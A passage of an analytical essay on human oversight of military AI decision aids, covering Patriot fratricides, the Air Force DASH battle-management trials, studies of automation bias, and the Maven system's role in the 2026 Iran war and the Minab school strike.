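Automated systems can also save lives. Without Patriot, some of the nine Iraqi missiles might have killed people. When the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without permission, it protected pilots but put the troops below at some risk, because a ballistic missile can hit before a crew is cleared to fire. Hawley says it was lucky that Iraq fired no more of them. He also accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insists on handling every shot, so operators can also trust a machine too little.

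People also made several of the errors. Sailors thought a climbing airliner was descending, an Iranian crew failed to align a radar, and an operator fired without the required permission. Software could have helped with all three, perhaps by showing clearly that the airliner was climbing or by disabling the system while its radar was misaligned. These cases therefore support automation that helps people notice mistakes, including the automation's own, more than they support simply handing more tasks back to people.

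*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittle and opaque systems are "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Patriot's overly broad missile criteria are a clear example of a design problem. But the Iranian radar and Gettysburg's identification equipment went wrong in service, and armed forces can change maintenance, training and orders long after buying a weapon.

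The hardest problem in learning from mistaken shootdowns is that accidents are a biased sample. An inquiry follows when a pilot is killed, but seldom when an interception is correct or when an operator rechecks a false alarm and holds fire. Because accident reports leave out these successes by machines and people, they can show how control fails but not how often.

Patriot's record in 2003 is unusual because both the correct and the mistaken engagements are public. Patriot engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were mistakes. Those two aircraft were shot down over the course of 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. The risk per sortie matters more to a pilot about to take off, while the 18 percent matters more to an officer looking at a new alarm. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If each is treated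 as an independent trial, the results are compatible with a long-run rate of about 2 to 52 percent.

The count still omits the false alarms that Patriot crews correctly rejected. To tell whether closer human control would have made the system safer, an analyst would need that number and an estimate of how many real missiles would have got through while people hesitated. Experiments can measure both how often people fire at false targets and how often they fail to fire at real ones, because the researchers know which alarms are false.

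## How do AI aids change the decisions of battle managers?

AI aids let battle managers decide faster and give them many more options. In one US Air Force trial, the best software also produced a much higher share of workable plans than the crews did on their own. It is less clear whether people notice when the software is wrong. The Air Force has published little about this, and academic experiments have found people accepting bad advice in some settings and rejecting good advice in others.

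### A list of 52 decisions

The Air Force bases its trials on the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which Colonel Jonathan Zall developed in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model lists 52 decisions that people make in command and control and the information each one requires. Thirteen of them are battle management decisions. The model gets its name from the idea that each decision should transform something on the battlefield. An Air Force official gave the example of "transforming a tank into a non-tank" in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

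The trials have covered three of the 13 decisions:

- **Perceive actionable entity:** working out what a force could do about an object, whether the rules permit it and whether it is worth doing. The answer may be an attack, but it may also be a rescue or a delivery of supplies.
- **Match effectors:** choosing the best available weapon, or other means, for the job. This includes weapon-target assignment.
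- **Generate battle courses of action:** adding everything else the job needs, such as tankers, jamming, routes and timing.

The result of each decision is an input to the next. For an enemy radar, one program might list bombing and jamming as permissible, another might rank a particular bomber and missile first, and a third might add a tanker and a route. The Air Force wants to buy a small program, or "microservice", for each decision, so that it can replace one without rebuilding the rest.

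This arrangement makes each program easier to test, but errors accumulate along the chain. If three programs each have an independent 90 percent chance of being right, and any mistake spoils the plan, 73 percent of plans will be sound. If each program is right 97 percent of the time, 91 percent will be. A battle manager who sees only the final plan may struggle to tell which step went wrong. Zall told DefenseScoop that the programs would work "behind the glass, mostly transparent to them", apparently meaning that operators would hardly notice them. He wants the software to do most of the computing so that people have more time for moral decisions and creative solutions.

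### The DASH trials

The Air Force tests such programs in two-week events called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the usual procedure. Battle managers first work through a simulated battle with their normal tools, which gives the Air Force a baseline to compare with the new software. Software teams watch them, write programs to help, and improve the programs as the battle managers try them in similar scenarios.

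| Trial | Participants | Decision tested | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | US and Canadian battle managers, five software teams | Perceive actionable entity | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | US battle managers, seven software teams | Match effectors | Recommendations in under 10 seconds, 30 times as many options |
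| DASH 3, September 2025 | US, Canadian and British operators, seven software teams | Generate battle courses of action | Best software: 97 percent valid, in under a minute. People: 48 percent valid, in about 19 minutes |
| MASH, May 2026 | US Air Force and Space Force operators, seven software teams | All three in sequence | One operator's estimate: five or six tasks in the time one had taken |
| DASH, July 2026 | Space Force-led crew with Air Force battle managers | Recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action | No performance figures in the official account |

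*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports the results of DASH 1. The colonel in charge said that the software's errors were "on par with human error". But if the error rate stays the same while the output triples, the number of errors that somebody has to find also triples. For example, if a crew gets 2 of 10 answers wrong, software that produces 30 answers at the same error rate will get 6 wrong.

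The crews in DASH 1 did the unaided run first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The Air Force could check this by having half the crews start with the software.

Major General Robert Claude said that in DASH 2 the software generated 10 plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to generate three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that this was 400 times as many plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, gave a much lower figure, sixteen times faster, in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. These figures are for producing recommendations, which a crew still has to read and judge, so the time to a decision falls by less.

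The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was again about as accurate as people. About 70 percent of one program's recommendations were valid, and officials estimated that a single correction would have raised this to more than 90 percent. The software teams had only two weeks to write their programs.

The most striking result came from DASH 3, where the best software's plans were valid about twice as often as the crews' plans, as Henley (2026) reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the comparison was hard on the people because the organisers had deliberately set unfamiliar problems. These involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare, which most of the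 participants had not trained for. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the data they knew.

People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best program reorganised the data and rewrote the narrative parts so that its software could use them. The comparison also sets the best of several programs, at 97 percent, against people's typical performance, at 48 percent. It would be fairer to compare the best program with the best crew, or the average program with the average crew. Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is large, and a junior officer in a real war could easily face unfamiliar problems and too much to read.

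MASH, the "multi-decision" version of DASH, connected programs from different companies so that each program's output went to the next. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six. This is one participant's impression after a week of practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way but that early trends in speed resembled those of the previous trials.

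Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that in July 2026 the organisers changed the rules of engagement during a simulated battle. This is a valuable test because software that keeps applying the old rules can produce a plan that looks sensible but is no longer permitted.

### What the trials did not measure

The published results cover the speed, number and validity of the options, but not how often people noticed a bad recommendation, understood why the software had made it, or overruled it. If a crew had approved everything from the best program in DASH 3, 97 percent of its plans would have been valid, so a high validity score does not show that anyone checked the software's work.

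To measure the human contribution, the organisers would need to report how often crews accepted valid recommendations and how often they rejected invalid ones. Both rates are needed because a crew could catch every invalid recommendation by rejecting all recommendations.

The software made some bad plans in DASH 2. It proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Clouds can hide a target from an infrared seeker. Some programs also failed to recognise particular messages. The commander of the squadron that hosts the trials told DefenseScoop that some decisions were wrong because the Air Force had not given the software any weather data, which a person would have considered automatically. In DASH 3, people added the effects of weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

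An operator would immediately spot a plan to send tanks on an air mission. But it takes expertise to notice that a plan with the right aircraft and target has the wrong sensor for the day's weather, because it looks much like a good plan.

The software may also propose options that its users know little about. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, but a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. A longer list of options helps by including such alternatives, but he added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. A battle manager in his position may see that using a satellite is a good idea in general but be unable to tell whether the software has chosen a suitable one.

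Participants' trust in the software grew. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that some plans in DASH 3 were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust in the system. She sensibly treated them as a starting point. Growing trust would be a problem if it led crews to stop checking for what the plans got wrong or left out, and the published results cannot show whether it did.

MASH came closer to the missing measurement. The organisers asked participants to look for flaws in the software's reasoning and report them to the developers sitting behind them. But people told to look for mistakes are probably better at finding them than a tired crew in battle.

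### Trusting the machine too much or too little

In 2004, long before DASH, the engineer and former US Navy pilot Mary Cummings warned that people tend to accept a computer's solution as correct and stop looking for evidence against it, and that time pressure can make this worse. She considered highly automated decision-making unsuitable for military command and control, where conditions change quickly and no aid is perfectly reliable.

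Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it is better than the alternatives.

Horowitz and Kahn tested for both distrust of AI and automation bias in an experiment published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make some users trust a system more than they should.

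*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were similar in age and education. The cadets were less prone to bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. This went against one of the study's hypotheses, reported by Defense One, that the pressures of battle would make military people more likely to trust faulty advice.

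Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the survey in May 2025, later than the public, and people had been learning about AI in the meantime. With groups of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. More importantly, the cadets were volunteers answering a survey for a small amount of course credit, so the experiment did not reproduce the pressure of battle.

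In the largest recent study of military personnel, participants trusted AI less than they trusted other people. Shandler, Shereshevsky and Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (*Black Box Warfare*, 2026; abstract in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

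This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers always defer to a computer. It is weaker evidence that they check its advice well, because the study compares their trust in software with their trust in human officers. Suppose only half of all proposed strikes are justified, and participants approve 80 percent of the strikes proposed by human officers and 70 percent of the strikes proposed by software. They show algorithm aversion, but they still approve far too many strikes from both. Shereshevsky himself stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

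People may well be more willing to doubt a machine when doubt is safe, which could explain why the Israeli participants behaved differently from the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 after trusting the symbol on its screen. The crew believed that a missile was coming at them, so doubting the machine could have been fatal. The Israeli participants were deciding whether to attack, and hesitating put them in no danger. An experiment that varied the danger of waiting could test this explanation.

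Ignoring good advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner even though its Aegis system had the correct information about the plane. This is not a clear case of algorithm aversion, however, because the sailors misread the data rather than reading it correctly and choosing not to believe it.

### When the software is usually right

More reliable software can make people worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, because someone who checks an aid that is almost always right rarely finds an error.

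If *q* is the share of recommendations that are valid and *d* is the share of invalid ones that people reject, then the share of all recommendations that are invalid but still get through is

(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)

An evaluator who counted only the bad plans that got through could mistake a crew that has stopped checking for one that checks carefully. If a program is right 70 percent of the time and its crew catches 90 percent of its mistakes, 30 bad plans get through in every 1,000. The same number get through if the program is right 97 percent of the time and the crew catches none of its mistakes.

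If an enemy used a new kind of decoy and both programs' accuracy fell to 50 percent, the careful crew would let through 50 bad plans in 1,000 and the other crew 500. Accurate software is still worth having, because a crew that catches even half of the software's mistakes will do better than either of these crews in normal conditions. But the software's record in normal conditions is little help in predicting how well its users will cope when conditions change.

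### How volume and pace change a decision

In DASH 2, two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Anyone who tried to read them all would have 0.6 seconds for each, so in practice a battle manager looks at the top few. The program's ranking therefore strongly influences which solution the manager chooses, even if every solution on the list is sound.

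In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund used "human-on-the-loop" to mean that the computer makes all the recommendations and does the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing", and people then "just make some final decisions". This is not the usual meaning of the term. A person still has to approve here, so the human is formally in the loop, but the computer has taken over much of the work of selecting what that person will consider.

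War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias from a related problem it calls the "triage trap". A commander with automation bias can see several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the workflow has narrowed the choices before the commander knows there was a choice to make. More scepticism about the recommendation would not help much, because the better option may not be on the screen. The article blames institutions that reward speed and apparent certainty, so a remedy would have to include changing what they reward.

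Faster software also saves time, and someone has to decide how to use that time. In the earlier example of a cruise missile attack, a crew had 43 seconds to decide after 30 seconds of tracking and identification. If software cut those 30 seconds to 10, the crew could spend the extra 20 seconds checking the target, or their commanders could give them more targets instead.

The captain in MASH described the second use. A crew that goes from one task an hour to five will make more mistakes in total unless its error rate falls to a fifth or less of what it was. The crew may also know less about each task. People who spend 50 minutes building a plan by hand learn which parts are fragile, and may remember that the tanker was only just in range. If they were given a finished plan, they would have to ask about these things.

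Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany argue more broadly that AI could greatly increase the destruction caused by attacks on the ground, even if every target were lawful and every recommendation accurate. The laws of war permit armed forces to attack lawful military targets but do not oblige them to attack every one, and forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they have not found enough targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who identify 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. At that rate, the system would generate more than 18,000 in a year.

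He presents this as theory, and it is unclear whether armies that want to destroy a great deal would do much less without such software. A shortage of bombs or aircraft would also limit the effect. The argument applies less to air defence, where the enemy decides how many missiles arrive and a quicker response mostly helps the defenders stop them.

### Ways to help people check

Designers have tried several ways to get people to examine a recommendation before accepting it. Most of the evidence comes from outside battle management.

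**Explanations.** Some programs in DASH 2 gave reasons for their rankings, and a battle manager told DefenseScoop that these gave users more confidence. In the Israeli experiments, more information about the target closed the gap in trust between software and human officers, and the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports more thoughtful evaluation. An explanation is useful as a safeguard only if it makes people more likely to accept good advice and less likely to accept bad advice. If it only makes them more confident, they will accept more bad advice too.

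**Delay.** Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people make decisions about food with help from an AI. Some had to wait for the AI's advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to give their own answer before seeing it. As a group, these measures reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. The wait was about half a minute, which would be reasonable for a planned air strike but would use up most of the 43 seconds in the cruise missile example.

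Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may be more practical, since it need not take long. Participants in the nine-country and West Point experiments identified the target before they received any advice, so both experiments may underestimate automation bias in systems that show the recommendation immediately, as air defence displays generally do.

**Showing uncertainty.** McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested 30 pilots with an aid that diagnosed ice on a simulated aircraft. Pilots who saw a continuously updated estimate of the aid's confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. A battle manager could benefit from a similar display, provided that the software's confidence estimates are accurate. A program without weather data may report complete confidence in an infrared missile, even though weather can impair the missile's seeker.

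Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained participants to run a simulated industrial process and deliberately exposed some of them to an aid's failures during the training. These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but they were still at risk of following bad advice. The experiment had only 24 participants.

The Air Force could easily add planted errors to its existing trials. The organisers of a DASH event could insert a few invalid plans into the software's output, without telling the crews which they were, and count how many the crews rejected and how many valid plans they rejected by mistake. They could repeat the test at different speeds to find out when crews can no longer check plans reliably.

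At a conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle management programmes, proposed a simpler safeguard, which is to start with narrow uses of AI, where people still have a "fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like. By that standard, a program that ranks familiar weapons for a familiar target would be a better starting point than the broader plans in DASH 3, where people most needed the software's help and were least able to check it.

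## Who chooses the targets when software proposes them?

Commanders formally choose the targets, but from options that analysts and software present to them. The United States began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026. With the help of a targeting program called the Maven Smart System, it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and one of the buildings it hit was a primary school.

### From stopping missiles to planning attacks

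Battle managers have long helped with attacks on ground targets, as when an AWACS crew passed a target's coordinates to a bomber during the Iraq war. Software such as Maven now also helps find the targets. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion in its 2027 budget for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management platform, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Palantir, which builds most of Maven, lists "battlespace management" first among the program's capabilities.

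A planned attack usually allows far more time than air defence. The crew in the earlier cruise missile example had 43 seconds to decide, but a military base may be on a target list for years. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual American procedure. US Central Command maintains a list that the United States has compiled over decades, military lawyers scrutinise it, and reviewers check each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Waiting is also less risky, because a building will normally still be there the next day. Lack of time is therefore a weaker reason to skip a human check than in air defence, although commanders can create a shortage of time by attacking a large number of places at once.

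Old information is a bigger danger in planned attacks. A radar track is seconds old, but a file on a building may be ten years old, and civilians may have since moved in or next door. Suppose 1 in 200 buildings on a target list passes from military to civilian use each year. About 5 entries in 1,000 will be wrong if analysts last checked the list a year ago, and about 34 if they last checked it seven years ago. An officer who has only the old file may not find the mistake, however long they study it.

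### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. At the time, American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS illustrates the problem with the commercial satellite company Maxar, whose chief technology officer said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Google was an early partner in Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over.

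The Maven Smart System is the program most users see. CSIS estimates that it has about 80,000 users. The table shows how a target moves through the system and is based mainly on the Pentagon's public demonstrations.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Decide which sources to connect, and keep them up to date |
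| Detection | Labels possible targets, for example by drawing a yellow box around a vehicle | Confirm or correct the label |
| Nomination | Suggests targets and ranks them | Select one to take further |
| Pairing | Proposes and ranks aircraft or missiles that could strike the target | Compare the options and pick one |
| Approval | Can assess the legal grounds for a strike, according to press reports | Decide whether to strike; this is the commander's responsibility |
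| Strike | Passes on the order and shows the results | Give the order and watch what happens |

The pairing step resembles weapon-target assignment in air defence. Users can compare weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the Guardian, reports that the system also considers stock levels and each weapon's past performance against similar targets. The information about the automated legal assessment comes from the same article.

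People act at every step, so Maven keeps a human in the loop and counts as a decision support system. But some of these actions are much stronger checks than others. An analyst who sees a yellow box around a tank in a clear image can tell whether the label is right, but an officer who picks from the top of a ranked list has to look further down the list to judge the ranking. People at later steps also can't consult a source that staff didn't connect at the first step. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has added more since, but their number matters less than whether they include the one with the crucial fact.

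The accuracy figures are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, such as poor weather, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved a good deal since then. The figures also cover only part of the job, because they measure how well it recognises objects in images, such as buildings, and not whether anyone has established who uses a building now.

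There is more evidence about speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence supports the claim about speed better than the claim about rigor and judgment, because matching the earlier cell's output with fewer people does not show how many mistakes either cell made.

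### A thousand targets in a day

One thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. No single person approved them at that rate, and staff had prepared many of them long before. If a cell of 20 people had split the targets and worked the full 24 hours, each person could have spent 29 minutes per target. The number of staff is not public, but Albergotti writes that thousands of people gather intelligence and build target lists before a conflict.

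The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, by the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. Senior officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them.

Commentators disagree about how much of this pace to credit to software. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) say the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. Both could be right if CSIS means the number of targets a staff can process and Kane and Chaudhry mean the number of strikes a force carries out, which also depends on its aircraft and missiles. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the software.

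Maven also contains Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. The company has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use. Language models let staff question the system in ordinary English, summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official quoted in a recent book on Project Maven said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

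Reports conflict on whether Claude proposed targets in Iran. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it, through Maven, to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets on the first day. The Decoder, citing The Washington Post, reports that the system as a whole suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates, and ranked them. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

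The New York Times' description is the most specific about Claude. The figure of 1,000 may partly come from confusing the targets US forces struck with those software suggested. Albergotti also says the military's AI is mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets, so it would have had less to do with fixed sites already on a list. But if a program marks a place as interesting and an officer then makes it a target, the program has influenced what US forces attack, even though it did not "create" the target.

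Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has set out the official position that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, RTÉ reports. He said AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 120 children, according to several reports. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

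The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base next door. A fence separated the two by 2016, and satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets, still labelled the building as military, and officers at Central Command used the agency's data to set the coordinates. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

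The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in information, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. Repeated agreement is weak evidence when everyone may be relying on the same mistake, as with the two Patriot batteries that both reported a missile in 2003.

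A second explanation is that officials knew the intelligence was old and went ahead anyway. Three sources told CNN in July that senior officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts, and that the decision to bypass them contributed directly to the strike.

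A third explanation, over-reliance on AI, comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, whom Bloomberg interviewed for an investigation in September. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists the four causes they gave as flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, so its headline overstates AI's role. A Chinese account of the findings, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence on possible targets.

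A Palantir spokesperson rejected the blame, saying the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in the UK and Europe, has called platforms like Maven "instrumental" to how the United States has conducted the war, according to NDTV, but has said that responsibility for how their output is used lies elsewhere.

Albergotti argued in March that people were to blame for the error and that AI would probably have avoided it. He said an internet search might have been enough to catch it, because the school appeared even in Iranian business listings. Reviewers who noticed something odd could also have asked for a software comparison of old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

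These explanations are mostly compatible. Reliance on AI could have contributed even if AI did not pick the school, because staff who think a program checks for old data have less reason to check for it themselves. Palantir may also be right that checking for old data was not its job, in which case some officers were depending on a check that nobody had made Palantir responsible for.

The accounts of the alerts are harder to reconcile. CNN's sources describe warnings that officials overrode, while Bloomberg's describe staff who relied on software to warn them. The published accounts do not establish whether the target-development platform was Maven or a separate system, or whether an alert appeared for this building. If an alert did appear, better software would have helped only if it made the warning harder to ignore. If no alert appeared, the Pentagon needs to connect its databases and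 tell users plainly what the program does not check.

The Pentagon's report would probably answer this, but it is still secret. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials intended to withhold the Pentagon's report until after the November elections, and noted that the United States had still not admitted to the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the war.

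American targeting rules include an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is also unclear whether Central Command carried it out. The Pentagon has not published how long anyone looked at the entry for the school, how many of the first 1,000 targets software proposed, or how many proposals officers rejected. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

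Some of these records may not exist. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when journalists and others pressed the department about earlier strikes in Iraq in 2024 that had reportedly killed civilians, the department said it could not determine whether AI had been used. An inquiry can hardly assess the effect of a recommendation that nobody recorded.

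### What witnesses told Congress

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives that investigates human rights but cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on the issue on 16 September 2026. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

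This does not contradict Admiral Cooper, because a person can make every final decision and still have little control over the outcome if deciding means accepting entries they have no time or means to verify. Steven Feldstein, the witness from Carnegie, told O'Connor in November that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them might be unable to keep up.

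The witness list leaned towards critics of military AI, and three of the five witnesses came from advocacy or policy organisations that campaign or publish on human rights. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions in June, had already warned that militaries were rapidly bringing AI into decisions about whom to target and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians. But the evidence from Minab supports the witnesses' narrower point about approval, since by every account people had reviewed the target.

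### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's armed forces used two comparable systems, Gospel and Lavender, in the war in Gaza that began in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes Gospel as a system that combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors to help commanders make rapid targeting decisions. Lavender helps to identify combatants by analysing patterns of behaviour. Both belong at the nomination step in the table above, because they propose targets that a person is supposed to approve.

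The main dispute is about what that approval involved. Responsible Statecraft, citing the Israeli and Palestinian magazine +972, says approval shrank to a few seconds of "rubber-stamping". +972's original 2024 report on Lavender quoted intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

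The Israeli military rejected this account at the time. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The military cited its rules and the officers described what they did, so the two sides are partly talking about different things. Staff under pressure can break an army's rules. But the officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't verify their account without logs showing how long analysts spent on each name and what they looked at.

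If the officers are right, the check was too weak for the kind of error it had to catch. An officer can often confirm that a vehicle is a tank by glancing at an image, but confirming that a man belongs to an armed group requires evidence from his communications, contacts and movements. If Lavender flagged 1,000 people and was wrong about 100 of them, checking only their sex would remove the women among those 100 and leave all the wrongly flagged men.

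A longer check would have been feasible. Reviewing 1,000 names takes about five and a half hours of work at 20 seconds each, and 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts, at 20 minutes each. An army at war could find the staff for that if it considered the check important, though perhaps not if it also wanted thousands of new names every week.

### Can a proposal settle the decision?

An article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes the usual distinction between decision support systems and autonomous weapons. On this view, the person who approves a proposed target still chooses it.

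In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems have escaped scrutiny because of a "flawed presumption" that they preserve human judgement. They say the systems' recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, also found that both decision support systems and autonomous weapons affect the role of humans in targeting decisions.

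The argument is roughly that no commander can consider every building in a country, so something has to reduce them to a list. The commander then judges only what is on the list, largely from the information that comes with it. Only rejecting an entry takes time and a reason, and a commander who knows nothing about a target beyond what the screen shows will seldom have grounds to reject it. In effect, the targets are chosen when the list is made. Kane and Chaudhry add that language models produce articulate recommendations with precise coordinates, which may encourage operators to defer to them too much. Precise coordinates do not show that a target is military, since they could be those of a school.

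The software's influence is better measured by whether a different program would have led to different strikes than by how many sites it excludes. If a program reduces 100,000 buildings to 1,000 and officers reject 50 of those, the program has excluded 99,000 and the officers 50, but most of the 99,000 are houses and shops that no lawful commander would have attacked anyway. Researchers could give similar teams of officers the same intelligence with the sites ranked in different orders, and compare what they approve. If the teams approved much the same targets, the officers would be choosing them, but if each team mostly approved the sites at the top of its list, the ranking would be largely determining what they approved.

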